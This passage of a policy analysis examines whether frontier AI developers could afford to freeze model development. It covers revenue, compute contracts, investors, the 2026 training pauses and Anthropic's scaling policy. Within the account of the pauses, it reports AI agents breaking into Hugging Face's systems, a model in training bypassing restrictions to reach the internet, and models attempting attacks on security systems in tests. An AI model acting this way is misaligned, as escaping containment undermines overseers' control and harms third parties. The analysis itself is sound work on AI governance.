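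No public account shows how much of the revenue would remain during a freeze. Anthropic has not published what each model earned at each age, or how many customers upgraded by choice. Even those figures would be limited, like Kim's data on switching, because they would come from a company that kept releasing models.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's models disappointed some customers just as OpenAI's impressed them. Mowshowitz thinks this is one reason Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 145% to 47%. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. This is only a partial test of how a freeze would affect revenue, because Anthropic was still releasing new models and customers could expect better ones soon.

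Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, and many have no long-term contract. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) notes that five customers supply about a quarter of revenue, so the decisions of a few customers could do serious damage. Hürriyet Daily News reports that on Vercel, a platform that routes requests between AI models, open models' share of the text processed rose from 13% in April 2026 to more than half in August, while Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers apparently moved cheap, high-volume work first and kept paying Anthropic for harder tasks. A freeze would put that better-paid work at risk, because a rival's successor model would have its greatest advantage on demanding tasks.

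### OpenAI and Alphabet

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified his reporting. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent about $2.76 that year, but only $1.04 in the first nine months of 2026. If OpenAI's finances have not improved as much, it has more to gain than Anthropic from a joint freeze and less money to survive freezing alone.

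Alphabet, Google's parent company, publishes no separate profit or loss for its Gemini models. Its annual reports list the cost of developing general AI models under group-wide activities, with other corporate expenses. Alphabet earns a large income from advertising that doesn't depend on having the best model. It could afford to freeze more easily than Anthropic, which has no business besides AI, but it could also afford to keep training while a frozen rival lost customers.

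### Profitable models and unprofitable companies

An AI developer can lose money every year even if every model it trains is profitable. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a simplified example in a 2025 interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison. A company spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. That year the company also spends $1 billion on its next model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 it spends $10 billion on the model after that. Each model earns twice what it cost, but the company loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025.

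The pattern has a simple formula. If each model brings in m times its training cost C a year later, and the next model costs g times as much, the company's profit in that year is

mC − gC = (m − g)C

In Amodei's example, a model earns twice what it cost to train (m = 2) and the next model costs ten times as much to train (g = 10), so the company loses eight times the cost of the previous model. It would make a profit if g fell below 2. Under a freeze g is zero, and the last model's income becomes profit for as long as customers keep paying, but the formula leaves out the continuing cost of running the model.

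It also treats training as a single bill for each model, though much of the money goes to experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on serving customers. Only a minority of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments and unreleased models. Counting only the final run therefore makes a model look more profitable than it was. A freeze would also save most of the experimental spending, though safety research and work on reducing the cost of serving customers would continue.

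Anthropic's split between research and serving customers is much harder to estimate. If it resembled OpenAI's in 2024, research and training would have used about $7 billion of the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter. That would leave less than $3 billion to serve customers who paid $17 billion, which seems too little. Before the filing, an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* estimated the company's margin at 44%. If that margin is the share of revenue left after serving customers, serving them cost about $9.5 billion, though this may include expenses other than computing. So a freeze might have saved Anthropic as much as $7 billion in the quarter, or well under half of that.

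### Freezing alone and freezing together

In an invented example, a developer has revenue of 100 a year. Serving customers costs 40% of revenue, and staff and other expenses come to 20 a year. Developing successor models would cost 50 in the first year and 100 in the second.

If everyone keeps training, revenue grows by half each year. If everyone freezes, revenue grows more slowly, as customers find new uses for the same models. If only this developer freezes, it keeps most of its revenue in the first year because customers stay out of habit, but it loses half of what remains in the second. The last column assumes that long contracts require the developer to pay half of its planned development budget even if it trains nothing.

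| | Revenue in years 1 and 2 | Profit in years 1 and 2 | Two-year profit | Two-year profit with contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps training | 150, 225 | 20, 15 | 35 | 35 |
| Joint freeze | 120, 130 | 52, 58 | 110 | 35 |
| Lone freeze | 90, 45 | 34, 7 | 41 | −34 |

Before contracts are counted, a joint freeze triples the developer's profit. A lone freeze is also slightly more profitable than the race over two years, but it leaves a business a fifth of the size. The joint freeze remains more profitable than the race as long as less than half of the development budget is unavoidable, while the lone freeze loses its advantage once the unavoidable part passes 4%.

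These results depend on the assumed revenue. If the lone developer still earned 80 in the second year, its two-year profit before contracts would be 62, and it could tolerate an unavoidable share of 18%. Price competition could also erase the gain from the joint freeze, because frozen models of similar quality would be close substitutes and competition law forbids their developers to agree on prices. A price cut of 30% with no increase in use would be enough. Larger cuts have already happened. Hürriyet Daily News reports that OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80% in July 2026.

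A developer can also have a reason to delay a freeze. If all the developers in the example stopped after the second year instead of at the start, the developer whose accounts are shown would then earn 115 a year, about twice what it would earn in an immediate freeze. Racing brings little profit while it lasts, but it enlarges the business that a later freeze would protect. A developer could therefore sincerely support a joint freeze and still want it to begin after its next model. As long as new models bring growth, it will have the same reason to delay again the following year.

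### Computing contracts

Anthropic's real contracts are large enough to change the result. By early November 2026 it had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The commitments run to 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after the end of September, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030.

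Four quarters like the third would bring Anthropic $67.8 billion, slightly less than its first year's commitments. The payments then average about $116 billion a year through 2030. Anthropic signed these contracts expecting much higher sales. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could strain its finances and increase the risk of default.

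Anthropic could use its cash to keep operating for a time during a freeze. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts its proceeds from the share sale at about $79.4 billion, and a private sale of shares to technology companies raised another $26 billion. Together, the three amounts come to about $237 billion.

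If a joint freeze held Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter level until the end of 2030, revenue would fall about $159 billion short of the company's computing commitments. Anthropic could cover that from its cash and have about $78 billion left to put towards staff and other costs. If it froze alone and its revenue immediately fell by half, the shortfall would be about $303 billion, more than all its cash. Both calculations assume that Anthropic could not cancel or renegotiate its contracts.

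In a freeze, Anthropic could cancel some of its contracts for computing capacity. Hürriyet Daily News reports at least $417 billion of firm commitments to rent chips and servers, a total that could nearly double if cancellable or planned contracts are included. Muppidi and Hirsch report that from 2027 Anthropic can leave its deal with SpaceX with 90 days' notice. That deal will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), so leaving it would then save about $37 billion a year. But Mowshowitz's account of the filing lists deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft under which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

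A developer could also try to rent its spare chips to others, if its contracts allowed. This would be easier if it froze alone, because rivals would still want more computing power, but it would be helping them train the successors it feared. In a joint freeze, every developer would have spare chips and the rental price would drop. The developer could instead use some of the capacity to let the trusted model spend longer on each answer, which may improve its work without further training.

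### Investors, suppliers and staff

Investors have paid for much more growth than a freeze would allow. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83 a share, counting staff share options and similar rights. That is 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Even if a freeze let Anthropic keep half of that revenue as profit, it would need 44 years to earn $1.5 trillion.

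Public shareholders could not order Anthropic to resume training. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the vote, and a trust without a financial stake elects four of the seven directors. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of other people it affects. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training for as long as safety required and not to give in to business pressure. The money from the sale makes that promise easier to keep. But investors who disliked a freeze could sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money for later computing bills.

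Some of Anthropic's largest investors have mixed interests. Google and Amazon each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, sell Anthropic computing power and resell its models. If Anthropic froze alone, Google's Gemini might gain customers, but Google's stake would lose value, and its cloud contract with Anthropic, which Rijo puts at $121.3 billion, might too. Google might therefore rather relax the contract than see Anthropic default. A joint freeze would put many such contracts in doubt at once. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the International Monetary Fund already fears a chain of falling share prices, harder-to-repay debts and revenue shortfalls if AI earns less than investors expect.

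Employees also own shares. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and founders up to a year, although other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. A freeze announced during that period would reduce the value of shares that staff could not yet sell. Once they could sell, researchers who wanted to train frontier models would have little reason to stay. If only one company froze development, they could join a rival and speed up its work. If all frontier developers froze together, none would be hiring researchers to train new models, so fewer might leave, but each company would have to decide how long to keep paying researchers whose work it had agreed to stop.

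## Cases in which developers paused training or held back a model

No frontier developer has tried an open-ended freeze, so the closest practical evidence comes from shorter stops. In 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training twice and cancelled the release of a finished model. Anthropic withheld one model from the general public for about four months and later postponed pretraining another.

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology, published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No major laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, within four months. GPT-4 kept its lead for almost a year, probably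 because rivals needed that time to catch up rather than because of the letter.

Anthropic briefly delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 after safety staff warned chief executive Dario Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests. After almost a week, these showed that the model was less capable than staff had feared, and Anthropic released it. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Amodei found even this decision painful because of market pressure.

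The stops of 2026 lasted longer and covered more of the work.

| Case | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Some reinforcement learning, including the largest planned run, and some testing and tool use | Smaller training runs, other research, products | Two weeks for some training, until 28 August for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | All training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Products already on sale | At most 11 days |
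| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Plans to train the same base model further | For good, for that version |
| Anthropic's Mythos | General release | Internal use, access for selected customers | About four months |
| Anthropic's next base model | Pretraining | Smaller-scale research, product releases | At least six weeks |
| Some newer Anthropic models | General release | Training and internal work | Until Anthropic can detect misuse better |
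| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Capability research with a new frontier model | Safety work, capability research with older models | 14 days per model |

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided for each kind of work whether it could safely resume. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, the company concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might be able to attack well-protected systems without human guidance, which gave it a second reason for caution. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this account and says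 that the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had paused parts of AI development for safety reasons for the first time. Work on products continued during the pause. Chief executive Sam Altman still expected to release new models soon and said that the pause would affect later ones.

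The large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs remained on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The exact length of the large run's pause is not known outside OpenAI. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, citing the *Guardian*, reports that OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had started or when it would return to its usual pace.

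OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but published no total. Experts told *Fortune* that the computing power used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is trivial for a company that spent $34 billion in 2025. Idle chips and delayed sales would cost more. OpenAI will also absorb the 20% computing overhead of its new monitoring instead of passing it on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company has not said what share of its computing it monitors, so the overhead can't be converted into dollars.

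Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause. Days before OpenAI's announcement, it had argued in a 186-page risk report that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were slowing some releases or giving selected partners access first, "but neither is stopping". The pause is therefore no evidence that one developer's restraint will prompt another's, at least within a few weeks.

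OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help review the break-in, and METR and the safety group Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. None of the three had the job of confirming that OpenAI had stopped the training it said it had.

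The pause ended with the launch of Astra. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, faced tests that tempted them to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without the usual safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI credits several long-running alignment projects for the improvement, so it is unclear how much the extra weeks contributed.

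So many people used GPT-6 Astra after its release in early September that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported this and also that Altman had used a staff meeting to raise the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. A company that can't serve all its customers may lose less revenue from a training pause than expected if it can use the idle chips to answer requests. OpenAI has not said whether it used training chips this way.

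### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got around the company's restrictions and gained limited internet access. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged an alert. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to the statement in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It resumed on 1 October.

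The full pause lasted at most 11 days, because OpenAI stopped one run first and widened the pause later. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, wrote on 28 September that the company had paused its most advanced training the week before, which puts the lower limit at about four days.

This pause covered all training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models, whereas in the summer the company had halted only some training and had let other work resume case by case. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model that had reached the internet, even though its training already penalised that behaviour. This is the only case here in which a developer abandoned a training run for good, but it involved one experimental model, and work on the others restarted within days.

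OpenAI published no figure for the cost. It had AI agents search its training systems for weaknesses, which Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* says took a vast amount of computing power. It now trains frontier models without internet access. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the systems and said on 23 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. The public learned of these findings three weeks after OpenAI had resumed training.

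During the pause, OpenAI also dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Beaumont reported that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between safety and other goals, quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Customers want persistence in a model that works alone for hours, so a developer that holds back a persistent model gives up something it could sell.

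OpenAI compared a new model with the one already on the market, found that the new one behaved worse, and kept selling the old one. Of all these cases, this comes closest to staying with a trusted model. But OpenAI kept the new model's base for further reinforcement learning, and in November, at most two months after cancelling that model, it released another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* points out that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's developer conference was the next day. This timing made it expensive for OpenAI to have no new top model. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had not released the model, but they did not have the full test results behind the decision.

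### Anthropic's four months with Mythos

Anthropic's longest delay affected customers but not its own staff. Amodei wrote in an October 2026 post that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches, a blog by a programmer who sharply criticizes Anthropic, quotes the post. Anthropic had said in April that Mythos was too dangerous for the public, though its staff and selected customers were using it.

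Amodei's estimate is plausible. In June, Claude Fable 5 took first place in one public ranking from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by a single point, so whatever lead Anthropic had in February had mostly disappeared. But Amodei had the most reason to emphasize what Anthropic gave up, and his estimate leaves out the benefit of having exclusive use of the model. Anthropic's staff were using it for research while competitors' staff could not, and the company believed it made its own staff far more productive.

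Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, although the company withheld Mythos from general release for most of the second quarter. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on sale, but a developer can evidently hold back its strongest model for months and still prosper if it has other good models to sell. A freeze would be harder because the developer would have no stronger model in reserve.

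Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term. He says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see. The selected customers could test Mythos, which no one could do with OpenAI's paused runs. Tech Trenches notes, however, that an unauthorised group also gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

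### The delay from November to January

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was dissatisfied with its progress on safety by then. Anthropic delayed pretraining to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay.

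Anthropic has given no cost in dollars, but it has said where the effort is going. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring teams, and that more than 100 other employees are following. The company now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. For a developer in a race, losing that many people from capability research may matter as much as losing the weeks.

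Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six months to a year over a Chinese competitor. The argument is sound if the finished model is also six weeks late.

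Critics replied that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders won't see when pretraining starts either, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The length of the delay is also unclear from the months alone, since a move from November to January could mean anything from five to 13 weeks.

Some independent evidence suggests that Anthropic moved the date. It had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month, and a company that puts a false statement in a prospectus risks legal action. Even Tech Trenches accepts this. The prospectus gave protection against theft as the reason, and the essay added alignment, so the purpose may have broadened in between, or Amodei may have told the public more.

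Delays are hard to judge because they can only be measured against a plan, and a company can write an ambitious plan and then miss it. A freeze would be simpler to judge because any successor model would break it, whatever release date the developer had planned, although inspectors would still need a way to detect the training.

Anthropic also put some general releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says the hold applies to new frontier models, while Tech Trenches mentions only some newer models. The hold slightly resembles a freeze because it has no end date, but it restricts only who may use a model. As with Mythos, Anthropic can keep training and using models that the public does not have.

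### The 14-day rule

Under its other new measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt. Amodei presents the rule as an experiment and a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. He wants Congress to require all frontier developers to wait longer.

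Requiring researchers to wait before using a new model would slow progress only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. These estimates depend on a single forecasting model, but the mechanism is plausible for a company that releases new models every month.

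Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's offer of 14-day waits wholly inadequate. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then add a delay of at most 84 days, and less if the company did useful research during the waits.

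No one outside Anthropic is known to be checking whether it follows the rule. Anthropic decides for itself whether a project counts as safety work or capability work, and many projects are both, since a better way of finding a model's mistakes can also make the next model more capable. Amodei suggests that an independent evaluator could judge such cases. Tech Trenches objects that the essay contains no promise to log which jobs used the new model or to publish the log.

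### Why the share price rose

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45 on the day of the announcement, according to the Associated Press story on WPXI. There are better explanations for the rise than the one that would suit supporters of a freeze, which is that investors rewarded the company for slowing down.

The prospectus had already disclosed the delay more than three weeks before the shares began trading. On the day the shares rose, MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Tech Trenches put the rise that morning at about 7%, so more than half of the day's rise came later, closer to when the funds had to buy. This timing is consistent with index buying as the explanation but doesn't prove it.

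The rise was also too large for the delay to be a likely cause. An extra $14.57 a share adds roughly $260 billion to the company's value, 15 times its third-quarter revenue. Six weeks of pretraining could not plausibly be worth that much. If the delay had cost the company $5 billion, say, that would have taken less than 30 cents off the share price, which nobody could have noticed on such a day.

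Investors may also have liked the laws Amodei asked for in the essay, which would slow Anthropic's competitors too and be easier for a rich company to comply with than for a small one. Even after the jump, the shares closed below their first trading price of $111.50.

### What reached the market in the meantime

New models kept appearing throughout these pauses, several of them from the company that was pausing.

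| Date in 2026 | Release | On hold at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August | Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash | Parts of OpenAI's work on Astra |
| Early September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Some of OpenAI's smaller experimental runs |
| 22 September | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAI's frontier training, at least in part |
| 28 September | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 | OpenAI's frontier training |
| 13 October | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
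| 9 November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's next pretraining run |
| 18 November | Google's Gemini 4 Neon | Anthropic's next pretraining run |
| November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic's next pretraining run |

Google released the most models. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for a slower pace.

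This list is poor evidence that rivals took advantage of the pauses. Developers prepare a model for months, so Anthropic can't have built Opus 5.5 in response to an incident at OpenAI two days earlier. Rivals would probably have released most of these models on about the same dates anyway. If a rival did speed up because OpenAI or Anthropic had slowed down, the effect would appear months later, when it would be hard to separate from other influences.

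The same lag between training and release protected the companies that paused. Anthropic had already trained Fable 5.2, so it could release that model while it delayed its next base model. A halt in training reduces releases only after the developer has used up the models it has in preparation, and most of these pauses ended long before that. A developer with finished models waiting would also find a freeze painless at first, but would lose customers later.

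### How a developer can win back lost time

A six-week delay in starting a training run may delay the finished model by less than that, because researchers can use the time to test ideas in small experiments, prepare data and find more efficient methods. The run then starts with a better training recipe and may have more chips.

If a developer delayed a three-month pretraining run by six weeks, and research went on halving the computing power needed every eight months, the rate cited in Carlsmith's essay, the run would need about 11% less computing power and take about 10 fewer days. If the company's supply of chips also doubled every six months, as Gan assumed in modelling a pause, it would have 17% more chips after six weeks, and the two gains together would shorten the run by about 22 days. The model would then be ready 20 days late instead of 42.

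This estimate is generous because a developer can add some improvements to a run that has already started, so it doesn't gain all of them by waiting, and because Anthropic has taken staff away from capability research. UA.News reports that Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research continues and will offset part of the delay, but by no means all of it.

How much lost time a developer can make up after a pause depends on which work it stops. Anthropic's delay leaves most research running. OpenAI's September pause also covered evaluations and the use of its most capable models with tools, so its researchers had less to work with. That kind of pause delays progress more per week and presumably costs more.

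A developer that continued research during a freeze would be increasingly tempted to break it. The developer would train no successor, but its researchers would keep learning how to train a better one, and to do so faster and more cheaply. After two years, the successor it was giving up would be far more valuable than when the freeze began. To prevent this, a freeze would have to limit capabilities research as well as training, and research is much easier to hide than a large training run.

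### Weeks of delay and a freeze without an end

Frontier developers can tolerate delays of several weeks, and sometimes months, without visible damage. A developer that loses six weeks falls behind by about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index, which few customers would notice. After a year it would be 14 points behind, so the effects of a short pause are a poor guide to the effects of a freeze.

None of the companies was trying to stop AI development. Amodei wrote in the same essay that stopping or pausing it was "both infeasible and undesirable", though he promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. OpenAI paused in the summer so that it could train and release Astra with better safeguards. These companies delayed a successor model but still planned to release one, so the cases don't show how a developer would behave if it planned no successor.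 Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement.

The cases are more discouraging about verification. Outsiders could see at once that OpenAI had not released GPT-6.1 Astra, but holding back a release does little to slow development. Stopping a training run does more, but outsiders mostly had to rely on the company's account of what had stopped and for how long. The outside experts who were given access were looking for security flaws and bad behaviour in models. A rival deciding whether to keep to a freeze would want to know whether the other company's chips were training anything, and none of these arrangements would have shown this.

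Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios that pacing should mean giving a laboratory enough time to meet a safety standard, rather than fixing the length of the delay in advance, according to The Next Web. A developer that paused on those terms and never met the standard would have frozen development without planning to. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but said that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to verify alignment. Both times OpenAI paused training, it decided within weeks that it had met its own standard for restarting. Anthropic will have to make the same decision about its next model in January.

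## Developers' written commitments and their clauses about competitors

Frontier developers have written down when they would stop training or hold back a model. Most of these commitments contain a competitor clause, which makes them depend on what rivals do. Anthropic made the strongest commitment. In 2023 it promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, regardless of what other companies did, except in an extreme emergency. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a commitment to delay only when it is well ahead, or when all its close rivals have strong safeguards that it can't yet match.

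### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made the earliest of these promises in its charter of April 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. It feared that late-stage work on artificial general intelligence would become a race without time for safety precautions. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to success first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

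This clause would not freeze AI development, because the leading project would continue with OpenAI's help. But it would remove one rival, and a leader with fewer rivals can stop more easily. It also offers the company that is behind a part in the leading project in return for dropping out, which an ordinary freeze does not.

OpenAI is not known to have ever applied the clause. The company decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to building AGI, and the charter has no rule for when several projects are close at once. When the lead changes every few weeks, each developer can reasonably believe that it will build AGI first.

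### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) set out its promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level specified the safeguards Anthropic would need to store and deploy models with a given degree of dangerous capability.

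Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that also counts better training methods) and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give an early warning, aiming for a sixfold margin before the real danger level. If a model triggered the warning before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and resume only once the safeguards were in place or the warning proved false.

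Part of the policy describes something close to a freeze. Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford to pause training new models, and to supplying its partners during the pause with the models they already had, which would have passed their safety tests. This differs from a freeze in that Anthropic meant to resume training as soon as its safeguards caught up.

Anthropic wrote that it would not treat a dangerous model as acceptable just because other companies' models were equally dangerous. It reserved the right to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI development so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and then only in consultation with governments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the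 most notable part of the document.

According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that gives their own views, the second version of the policy, published in October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would also have to press the US government to act. This clause was in a footnote, while the summary at the front of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

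### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all developers do and no single company can remove it. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

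Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons in its announcement. It said that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards planned for later levels. The research institute RAND, for example, had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible.

Anthropic also found that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The release cadence directly weakened the commitment here, since a developer can't stop at a dangerous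 model if it replaces each model before anyone has finished measuring the danger.

Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish a risk report every three to six months, and grade itself against a list of public safety goals, regardless of what its rivals do. The stricter measures are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

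Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's new policy reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing. If Anthropic thought rivals were as likely to have strong safeguards as not, it would have too little evidence to lower its own under the old policy or to raise them under the new one.

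### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the duties that depend on competitors. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to have still been current in mid-November, when the newest dated item on Anthropic's policy page was its August risk report.

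| Scenario | Trigger and evidence | Duty | End of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and release until it can | Anthropic has the argument, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
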